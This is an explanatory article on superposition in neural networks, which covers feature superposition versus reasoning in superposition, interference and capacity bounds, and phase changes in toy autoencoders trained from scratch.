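# Superposition in language models: fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch

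## What does superposition mean in a language model?

In research on language models, superposition means that one vector inside the network represents several things at once, added together. Researchers use the word for two different claims, either of which can be true of a network without the other. The first, about capacity, is that a layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The second, about reasoning, is that a single internal vector holds several candidate next steps before the model has selected any of them.

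*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared off-the-shelf, fine-tuned and from-scratch models and found signs of superposition only in those trained from scratch. The experiments tested the claim about reasoning, not the one about capacity, so they don't show whether ordinary language models crowd their features together.

### Hidden vectors, features and neurons

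A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. The model first replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. Each layer then takes the vector at every position in the text, mixes in information from earlier positions, and passes on an updated vector of the same length. These intermediate vectors are called hidden vectors, and their length, *m*, is the layer's number of dimensions. QwQ-32B, one of the models in the comparison above, has 64 layers and an *m* of 5,120. An output layer converts the last hidden vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

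A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog". The usual working picture gives each feature a direction in the space of hidden vectors. If there are *n* features, with values $f_1, \dots, f_n$ (zero when a feature is absent) and directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the hidden vector is

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n.$$

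The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks really work this way. It is a weaker claim than it sounds, because working out whether a feature is present can take complicated nonlinear processing, and only the final step of writing its value into the vector is a plain sum (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). In a familiar example of linear representation, the word-embedding vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in a large model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, that is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it.

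Saying that features are in superposition assumes that those features are directions, but not that every concept is. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that some concepts are directions from the claim that all of them are, and notes reported counterexamples to the stronger claim.

A feature often has no neuron to itself, where a neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's activations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They checked whether it was responding to some subtle property common to all three, and it wasn't. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret because when a neuron with five meanings connects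 to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, since features must share neurons when a layer has more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with a simple example. Two features start on two neurons, one each, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and two neurons are enough for two features.

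### Pretraining, fine-tuning and "from scratch"

Developers pretrain a language model by starting with random weights and adjusting them on a very large body of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a narrower task, such as following instructions or solving one kind of puzzle. Training from scratch is any training that starts from random weights.

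By that definition, every pretrained language model was trained from scratch on text, but in the comparisons the phrase usually refers to much smaller networks. The from-scratch models of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues are GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 12 layers and a vocabulary of 40 symbols, trained only on graph puzzles. Their fine-tuned models are GPT-2 itself (124 million parameters) and three SmolLM2 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, all pretrained on general text before being trained on the puzzles. The main difference between the two groups is therefore whether they were first trained to predict ordinary text, but they also had different vocabularies and used different versions of the training procedure.

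Research on capacity also uses both models trained from scratch and fine-tuned models, but different ones. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny toy networks from random weights on synthetic data. Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned production version of Claude 3 Sonnet, not its pretrained base.

### Two examples, one formula

In *feature superposition*, a layer represents more features (*n*) than it has dimensions (*m*), using overlapping directions from which the features can still be read back. The last condition matters because even a two-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions.

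A layer with two dimensions can represent three features, such as whether the text is in French, whether it mentions a dog, and whether it contains computer code. In the geometry that Shi and colleagues work through, each feature has a direction of length 1, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the inner product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction. If only "French" is active, with value 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½ each, since the cosine of 120 degrees is −½. Those two false readings are interference, the error that active features cause in the readings of others. The common activation function ReLU sets negative readings to zero, which removes the interference here and makes all three readings exactly right.

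If French and dog are both active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, leaving the two correct features at half strength. If all three features are active at the same value, the arrows cancel and the hidden vector is zero, as it is for a text with none of the three. The scheme therefore depends on few features being active at once.

*Reasoning in superposition* is one hidden vector carrying several candidate next steps or answers at the same time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use a puzzle with invented words: every dax is a wug and also a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple? Drawn as a graph, the puzzle has two arrows leaving "dax", and only the one to "wug" leads on to "blicket". A model that writes out its reasoning has to name one of them next. A hidden vector could instead be

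$$h = a_{\text{wug}}\, u_{\text{wug}} + a_{\text{zug}}\, u_{\text{zug}},$$

where the *u*'s are the directions for the two nodes and the *a*'s are the weights on them. With equal weights, perpendicular directions and a total length of 1, each node gets a reading of about 0.71. Later computation could follow both arrows and drop the dead end when it turns up.

Both examples are weighted sums of directions, which is presumably why they share a name. The second involves no crowding, since its two directions fit in two dimensions without interference. The experiments often have enough dimensions to avoid crowding too. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (Gu and Fu, 2026) reports a test on graphs of 50 nodes in a 64-dimensional space, and the from-scratch puzzle models above had 40 symbols and up to 768 dimensions, so every node could have had its own perpendicular direction.

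Gu and Fu call feature superposition and reasoning in superposition "mathematically distinct despite the shared name". The formula is the same, but the claims are different. In feature superposition, the active terms are all true together (the text is in French *and* mentions a dog), and the claim is about how many directions a layer has available across all its inputs. In reasoning in superposition, the terms are competing alternatives, and the claim is about what one vector contains at a given moment. A model could represent a million features in a few thousand dimensions and still represent only one possible next step at a time.

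A single network can both pack in more directions than it has dimensions and hold several candidates at once. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 dimensions, so its token directions must overlap even before any are mixed. The two kinds of superposition would probably interfere with each other there, because packing relies on few directions being active at once and holding several candidates activates several.

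There is less agreement on how to define the reasoning sense precisely. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues require the hidden vector to encode a distribution over multiple candidate continuations, expressed in terms of tokens. Gu and Fu say the literature has no settled definition. In theirs, the state must not be concentrated on a single node or leave out any node reachable at that step, and it must give almost no weight to unreachable nodes. This is much stricter. A vector with most of its weight on "wug" and a little on an irrelevant node would arguably meet Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' definition but fail Gu and Fu's.

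### Written reasoning, latent thoughts and the tools for reading them

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes as ordinary tokens before its answer. At each step the model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary, picks one token, and continues from it. The text does not record the other promising candidates. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats this as a limit on bandwidth, because a token from a vocabulary of size *V* can convey at most log₂ *V* bits, or about 16 bits for 50,000 tokens.

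A latent thought is a vector that goes back into the model in place of a written reasoning token. There are two common ways to make one. Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training, averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model has just computed. Coconut trains the model to take its own last hidden vector as the next input. Either kind of vector can encode noise, but because it doesn't have to match a single vocabulary entry, it can also in principle encode several continuations at once, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains.

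Researchers often use the logit lens, which a writer called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, to find out what a hidden vector contains. It applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden vector, as if that vector were the final one, and shows which tokens the vector favours. If a latent thought came out at 60% "wug" and 30% "zug", that would suggest the vector represents two candidates, while 99% "wug" would give little sign of a second. But a spread of probability doesn't always mean there are several lines of reasoning. When a Soft Thinking vector mixes "(" and "{", the model is only unsure about punctuation.

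A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a named property from hidden vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Failure is ambiguous too. Shi and colleagues store two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and show that a linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it once the features are rare enough. (What Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call "entity-level probing" involves no trained classifier. It is a logit lens reading restricted to the names in the puzzle.)

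### Where the word came from

The term "superposition" dates back to at least 2016, although Gu and Fu trace it to Elhage and colleagues in 2022. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues wrote that the senses of a word lie in "linear superposition" inside its embedding. Their example was "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Their theory predicts that the vector for "tie" is roughly the sum of the vectors its senses would have had separately, each weighted by how often the word is used in that sense.

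Arora and colleagues tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into made-up ones throughout a corpus, training vectors for the made-up words, and comparing these with the predicted sums. For one standard kind of embedding, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with a thousand merged pairs and 0.77 with thirty thousand. They then expressed every word as a combination of at most five directions from a shared stock of about 2,000, in a space of 300 dimensions. This fits the capacity sense of superposition, because there are more directions than dimensions. It also partly resembles the later reasoning sense, because the senses of "tie" are alternatives and a given sentence normally uses only one.

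Olah and colleagues applied the word to neurons in 2020, suggesting that networks spread a feature over many neurons to fit more features into a limited number of them. The 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues gave the capacity sense its standard form and demonstrated it by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more than two, in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues did not claim the idea was new, and they thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

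The reasoning sense grew out of work on latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut in 2024 and argued that its latent thoughts perform something like a breadth-first search, exploring several branches of a graph at once. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues built a transformer by hand that solves graph problems this way, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues credit them with popularizing the term "superposition" for it. Soft Thinking appeared the same year. Evidence against reasoning in superposition came in 2026, from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues and from an analysis of Soft Thinking. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes that analysis, in which the most probable token dominated the model's next prediction.

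The meaning of "superposition" has continued to broaden. *SuperThoughts* (2026) uses the word in its subtitle, but it compresses pairs of *consecutive* reasoning tokens into one vector, so the vector represents part of a single reasoning path rather than two alternatives. *MUX* (2026) likewise trains each latent thought towards a weighted sum of the tokens in one stretch of written reasoning, and argues that vectors of this form can also hold several hypotheses during a search.

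## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

A space with *m* dimensions has at most *m* directions at right angles to one another, so feature superposition always causes some interference. The amount a layer can tolerate depends on how many features are active at once and on the decoder, the rule that turns the hidden vector back into feature values.

### Signal and interference

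Write the feature values as a list $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$ and put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$ with *m* rows. The weighted sum that makes up the hidden vector is then $h = Wf$. A linear readout of feature *i* takes the inner product of $h$ with some vector $v_i$:

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j.$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

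The vector $v_i$ can differ from $w_i$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call $w_i$ the representation vector and $v_i$ the probe vector, and illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along its own direction also picks up 0.6 of "happy". The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the "happy" direction and has an inner product of 1 with the "cat" direction, so it reads "cat" exactly.

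This trick can't remove all the interference once *n* exceeds *m*. For every probe to read its own feature exactly and pick up nothing from the others, the *n*-by-*n* matrix of inner products $v_i \cdot w_j$ would have to be the identity, which has rank *n*, but this matrix has rank at most *m*.

A high cosine similarity between two feature directions is not enough to show that a network confuses the two features. Garg and colleagues add one long vector to every feature direction, and a different long vector, almost perpendicular to the first, to every probe. The feature directions then nearly coincide, and each probe is nearly perpendicular to the feature it reads, but the readout still works. This can't happen if every vector has a length close to 1.

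### The formal definition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition for a set of features by two conditions. Under the overlap condition, each feature's direction has a non-zero inner product with at least one other direction in the set. Under the recovery condition, a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to a stated tolerance ε. They measure recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains,

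$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)},$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the decoder's output. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is what a decoder gets by always returning the feature's average. The recovery condition is $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$ for every feature in the set.

The overlap condition excludes neurons that are polysemantic only because of a rotation. A rotation changes which neurons respond to which features but leaves every inner product between directions unchanged. In the 45-degree example from Shi and colleagues, the rotated directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and their inner product is −½ + ½ = 0.

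The definition is in one respect looser than "more features than dimensions", because "cat" and "happy" satisfy it with two features in two dimensions. To measure capacity, Shi and colleagues count the recoverable features per dimension, which they call the packing degree. The packing degree can't exceed 1 if all the feature directions are perpendicular.

Prieto and colleagues also distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder can meet the tolerance, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear decoder can. The smallest possible example of superposition is non-linear.

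### Two features in one dimension

A layer can store two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability *p* = 0.05 and 0 otherwise, in opposite directions on a single axis, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU decoder returns ReLU(*h*) for the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) for the second. The best linear decoder returns 0.05 + *h*/2 and 0.05 − *h*/2.

| Active features | Probability | *h* | ReLU decoder | Best linear decoder |
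|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and −0.45 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.45 and 0.55 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active. Its mean squared error is *p*² = 0.0025 per feature, against a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.0475, so it explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The linear decoder explains exactly 50%, and making the features rarer doesn't raise this share. Any slope that raises the estimate of the first feature when that feature is active lowers it by the same amount when the second feature is active.

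The alternative is to give the whole axis to the first feature and always return 0 for the second. That gives a total error of *p* = 0.05, while sharing the axis gives 2*p*² = 0.005, a tenth as much. Returning the second feature's average instead of 0 only lowers the error to 0.0475. Sharing has a lower error than the version that returns 0 whenever *p* is below ½.

Elhage and colleagues explain why the nonlinearity matters so much. For equally important features, the loss of a purely linear network behaves roughly like

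$$\sum_i \big(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows with every overlap, positive or negative. In this linear case, representing more features than there are dimensions never helps. With a ReLU on the output and one feature active at full strength, the second sum becomes $\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$, where $b_j$ is a bias. When the bias is zero, negative overlaps add nothing to this sum. A slightly negative bias also removes the contribution of small positive overlaps, but it lowers the readings of active features.

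All of this assumes independent features, and correlation can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two features are always active together with the same value, and both point the same way along the axis with length 1/√2. Reading either one along its own direction gives half its value from itself and half from its partner, so the total is correct without any nonlinearity. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In their networks, trained to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, "December" contributes to the reading of "Christmas". This works less well for unusual combinations. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the usual companions are missing.

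### Three directions in a plane

When three features are represented by directions 120 degrees apart, activating all three equally gives a hidden vector of zero, the same as activating none, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features never changes the hidden vector.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. With red, green and blue assigned to the three directions, a dark red with values (⅓, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with values (1, ⅔, ⅔). But if at most two components are active and none is negative, each point corresponds to exactly one colour.

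When two of the three features are active at value 1, the hidden vector *h* still determines both values exactly, even though a ReLU readout returns only ½ for each. A decoder that searched for the smallest non-negative values consistent with *h* would recover both 1s, so the half-strength readings come from the choice of decoder. But no decoder can tell all three features being active at value 1 from none being active, because the three feature directions sum to zero and *h* is the same in both cases.

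### How much overlap is unavoidable?

Suppose every direction has length 1. The matrix of all their inner products, $W^\top W$, has *n* ones on its diagonal and at most *m* non-zero eigenvalues, which forces the squares of its entries to sum to at least *n*²/*m*. The diagonal accounts for *n* of that total, so

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ \ge\ \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, *n*(*n* − 1), and taking the square root gives the Welch bound on the largest overlap:

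$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

For three directions in a plane, the bound is ½, and the 120-degree arrangement meets it. For a layer as wide as GPT-2's (*m* = 768) with ten times as many features (*n* = 7,680), the bound is about 0.034, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees between two directions. Adding more features hardly raises the bound, which never exceeds 1/√768, or about 0.036.

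The Welch bound is a minimum that often can't be reached. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, directions meet it only if they form an equiangular tight frame, a balanced arrangement in which every pair overlaps by the same amount, and such frames don't exist for every *m* and *n*. With five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.61, but the best achievable value is 0.81. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036, yet among the 29 million pairs that 7,680 features make, the worst overlap would be around 0.2. The bound shows that features packed ten per dimension need not overlap severely. It can't show that a trained network arranges its features this well, and it doesn't account for which features occur together.

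Suppose ten features are active at value 1, each pair of features overlaps by 0.034, and the decoder reads each feature along its own direction. If the contributions from other features have mixed signs and partly cancel, a typical error is about √10 × 0.034, or 0.11. If they all have the same sign, the error is 0.34. In both cases, a threshold at ½ separates the active features from the inactive ones.

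Yet the same readout explains variance very poorly. A feature that is active on ten inputs in 7,680 has a variance of about 0.0013, while the mean squared interference is about 0.012, nine times as large. The best possible linear readout does only slightly better. Shi and colleagues derive a minimum error that implies that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, a linear readout explains on average at most *m*/*n* of the variance, or 10% here. For two features in one dimension, the limit is the familiar 50%. A linear readout can therefore detect features well but reconstruct their values poorly, so an estimate of how many features fit means little unless it is clear whether it concerns detection or reconstruction.

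### Feature capacity

The Welch bound concerns the worst pair. To measure how much of the space each feature gets, researchers use feature capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes *j* = *i*. Elhage and colleagues call it feature dimensionality, and Shi and colleagues show that their formula is equivalent to the "capacity" that Scherlis and colleagues defined in the same year. A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, a full dimension to itself. With directions of length 1, the standard arrangements give:

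- an opposite pair: 1/(1 + 1) = ½ for each feature;
- three directions at 120 degrees: 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔;
- a regular pentagon: 1/(1 + 1.5) = ⅖.

The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, *m*. The pair uses up its one dimension (2 × ½), and the triangle and the pentagon each use up two (3 × ⅔ and 5 × ⅖). With 7,680 features in 768 dimensions, the average capacity can't exceed one tenth. The fractions ½, ⅔ and ⅖ also appear in trained toy networks.

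A feature's capacity doesn't determine whether any decoder can recover it. Squaring the inner products discards their signs, so two independent features pointing in the *same* direction also have a capacity of ½ each. The layer then stores only $h = f_1 + f_2$, from which no decoder can recover which of the two is active.

### What different decoders need

Let *n* be the number of features and *k* the largest number active on any one input. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read every feature to within ε, on every input with at most *k* active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order *k*² log *n* is enough and that a width of order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*) is necessary. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. When more features are active at once, the layer must be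 wider, and the required width grows roughly as *k*².

The factor of *k*² comes from assuming the worst case, where the errors from all *k* active features push a reading in the same direction. To keep the total error within ε, each feature can then contribute an error of at most about ε/*k*. Overlaps between random directions shrink like 1/√*m*, so *m* has to grow like *k*²/ε².

The harder half of the proof shows that no choice of directions and probes can avoid this requirement. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one interferes with the other by more than ε/*k*. Counting these pairs shows that at least one feature receives interference of that size from at least 2*k* others. The interference from at least *k* of those has the same sign, so it adds up, and an input that activates exactly those *k* features gives a wrong reading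 for the feature they interfere with.

Such an input might never occur in real text. Vompa instead fixes the set of active features in advance and draws the directions at random. The contributions to a reading then tend to cancel, so their total grows like √*k*, and a width of order *k* log *n* is enough.

The difference is large at realistic sizes. For 7,680 features, ten of them active, an error below ½ and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula without noise gives a width of about 1,140. The random construction of Garg and colleagues gives about 18,000, which is more than one dimension per feature and so no use at this size. However, Vompa's 1% is the chance of a wrong reading for one given set of active features, whereas Garg and colleagues' 1% is the chance that the directions are unsuitable for a guarantee on every permitted input. In Vompa's simulations of up to 4,096 features in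 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting, an approximation closely related to the formula came close to the observed failure rates where failures were rare.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for a decoder with a bias and a ReLU, when features are either 0 or 1 and the decoder only has to identify the active ones. If the feature directions are spread evenly enough, the decoder can handle on the order of *m*/log *n* active features when they are active at random, but only about √*m* when it must succeed on every combination. In their example, which uses an equiangular tight frame to place 50 features in 25 dimensions, their formula guarantees success for any three active features, and the decoder correctly identifies six.

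In the worst case, the ReLU hardly reduces the width a layer needs. Garg and colleagues prove that the required width remains nearly quadratic in *k* even with a bias and any increasing activation function. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where a ReLU raised the explained variance from 50% to 95%. In that example, a threshold of ½ on *h* already detects the first feature on every input where the ReLU decoder does, so the ReLU improves the estimated values without making the feature detectable on any new inputs.

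Basis pursuit, a more powerful decoder, does better even in the worst case. It comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover mostly-zero lists of numbers from few measurements. Among all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed *h*, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Results from 2006 by Candès, Tao, Donoho and others show that, with suitable directions, basis pursuit exactly recovers every input with up to *k* active features at a width of order *k* log(*n*/*k*).

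| Decoder | Sufficient width, up to a constant | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map (Garg and colleagues) | *k*² log *n* | Every reading within ε, for every input with up to *k* active features |
| One linear map, random directions (Vompa) | *k* log *n* | Every reading within ε with high probability, for a fixed active set |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | *k* log *n* | Correct active set with high probability, for randomly active features and well-spread directions |
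| Sparse optimisation (compressed sensing) | *k* log(*n*/*k*) | Exact values, for every input with up to *k* active features |

None of these results shows how many features a trained network contains. Garg and colleagues choose directions and probes to suit the task, and Vompa assumes random directions, but training may not produce either arrangement. Shi and colleagues point out that basis pursuit needs a stronger property than well-separated directions. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees are as spread out as possible, but "all three" and "none" still give the same hidden vector. Random directions usually have the required property if the layer is wide enough, but we would have to check whether a trained layer has it.

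It is also unclear which row of the table applies to a transformer. A single layer usually applies a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, which is much less computation than solving an optimisation problem. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run an iterative decoder similar to basis pursuit, and concludes that language models could pack features more densely than linear readouts can decode. If they do, a failed linear probe would be weak evidence that a feature is absent, but the proof shows only that transformers can do such decoding.

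A network also has to compute with the features it stores. Garg and colleagues observe that the next layer has only as many linear probes as it has neurons, so it can't extract an exponential number of features one by one. Shi and colleagues describe a sharper limit, which Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 for certain families of yes-or-no functions. Under assumptions about depth and parameters, a network of width *m* can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* such functions, although storing that many answers takes a width that grows only with the logarithm of their number. The exponential figures for storage are therefore a poor guide to how many features a network could use.

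## When does training from scratch produce feature superposition in small models?

Training may not find overlapping feature directions even when a layer could hold them. Researchers have mostly studied what training finds in networks small enough for them to know every feature in advance. All the networks in this section were trained from random weights on one narrow task, and none was trained to predict text. None of them works through a chain of reasoning steps, so they provide evidence only about feature superposition.

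### Three outcomes for a feature

Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The encoder computes $h = Wf$. The decoder reads each feature along its own direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

Because both steps use the same matrix $W$ (the weights are "tied"), each feature has only one direction to examine. In the training data, each feature was independently 0 with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

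$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\Big].$$

One set of networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. When every feature was always active (*p* = 1), the network gave each of the five most important features its own perpendicular direction. It did not represent the other fifteen, and output their averages. Networks without the ReLU did the same at every value of *p*. As *p* fell, the networks with the ReLU represented more features by placing them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The less important features were paired first, while the most important kept their own dimensions. At the lowest values of *p*, all the features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

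A feature could therefore get its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or be left out. To find the boundaries between these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and *p* from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They also calculated the loss for three candidate solutions: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, and storing both in opposite directions.

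The comparison is simple enough to do by hand. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance *I*, no greater than 1. Dropping the second feature and always returning its average costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. As with the yes-or-no features earlier, opposite directions cause errors only when both features are active. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. The expected cost is $(1+I)\,p^2/6$, so sharing is cheaper when

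$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}.$$

For equally important features, the threshold is about 0.57. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 0.16, because sharing also makes the reading of the more important feature less accurate. The best solution changes abruptly where the two losses are equal, and the trained networks also showed a sharp boundary. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with physics, and the map of outcomes a phase diagram.

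Shi and colleagues describe a possibility beyond the three candidates, a "confused feature" regime that Tom McGrath calculated for the same network without a bias. When both features are important and usually active, the network can point them in the same direction and return half their sum for each. With equal importance and *p* = 1, this gives a loss of 1/12, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 1/3 because there is no bias to supply its average. This isn't feature superposition because, although the directions overlap, the network can't recover the features separately.

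### Typical runs and best runs

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at ½ over a wide range of *p* rather than falling smoothly as features became rarer, because the model had arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Besides pairs, triangles and pentagons, Elhage and colleagues found tetrahedra, with ¾ of a dimension per feature, and square antiprisms, with ⅜. They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

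Small changes in frequency can also make a network drop a feature. Five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, formed a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one of them rarer, the others moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution became two opposite pairs, without the rare feature. So a feature can be too rare for a network to represent, even though rarity usually encourages features to share dimensions.

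Gradient descent often failed to move from one arrangement to a better one, so they trained each of these networks several times and kept the best. For a version that also had a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes individual neurons meaningful, they trained 1,000 networks per setting and showed only the one with the lowest loss. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron in the best network responded to a single feature when *p* was at least about 0.5. When *p* was 0.04 or less, each feature used a pair of neurons, and five neurons make exactly ten pairs. These results show what low-loss solutions look like, but a single training run may end at a solution with higher loss.

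### The kurtosis condition

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) derived an exact condition for sharing in a network that is easier to analyse. The condition depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. For a variable $f$ with mean 0 and variance 1, kurtosis is the average fourth power, $\kappa = \mathbb{E}[f^4]$. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

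The network's task is to output one number, $\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. It has *m* neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up their outputs with a bias. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the loss from representing features too weakly, and the second is the loss from interference. Higher kurtosis increases the first sum without changing the second, so it favours representing more features with some overlap between them.

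When a model has two features of importance 1 and a single neuron, dropping one feature gives a loss of κ − 1. If the features share the neuron equally, the best squared length for their directions is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which gives a total loss of 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing gives the lower loss exactly when κ is greater than 3, and Scherlis and colleagues show that the same threshold holds for any number of features and neurons. At or below it, the *m* most important features get a dimension each and the rest get none.

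Above the threshold, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. If λ is the importance at which a feature gets a whole dimension and κ is the kurtosis, then features with importance between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ each get a fraction of a dimension, and less important features are not represented. This range widens as kurtosis rises.

Rare features tend to have high kurtosis, but the probability at which they cross the threshold depends on the values they take when active:

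- If active values are uniform over a range centred on zero, κ = 9/(5*p*), which exceeds 3 when *p* is below 0.6.
- If active values are normally distributed around zero, κ = 3/*p*, which exceeds 3 whenever the feature is ever inactive.
- If active values are always plus or minus the same amount, κ = 1/*p*, which exceeds 3 only when *p* is below ⅓.

For uniform features active 5% of the time, κ is 36. A feature then gets a share of a dimension even if its importance is only slightly more than 1/17 of what it would need to get a whole one.

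The result assumes that the features are independent and identically distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, that the neurons square their inputs, and that the loss is the squared error of a single summed output. These are strong assumptions, and the autoencoder above breaks several of them, including the zero mean, since its features are never negative. Its threshold of 0.57 for equal importances is close to 0.6, but the two numbers come from different calculations.

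Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with other activation functions, including ReLU, and found phase diagrams with the same general shape. At low kurtosis, features switched sharply between having a full dimension and having none, while at high kurtosis they shared dimensions more gradually. The squaring network put all its sharing features into one large group, whereas the autoencoder often formed separate opposite pairs. Each neuron in the squaring network therefore mixes many features, so no rotation of the layer can separate them.

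### Correlated features

Real features are rarely independent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that were always active together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the networks made the features in each pair perpendicular, so that features active at the same time didn't interfere. With three pairs this was impossible, and the networks put the features in each pair side by side. Features that were never active together went in opposite directions.

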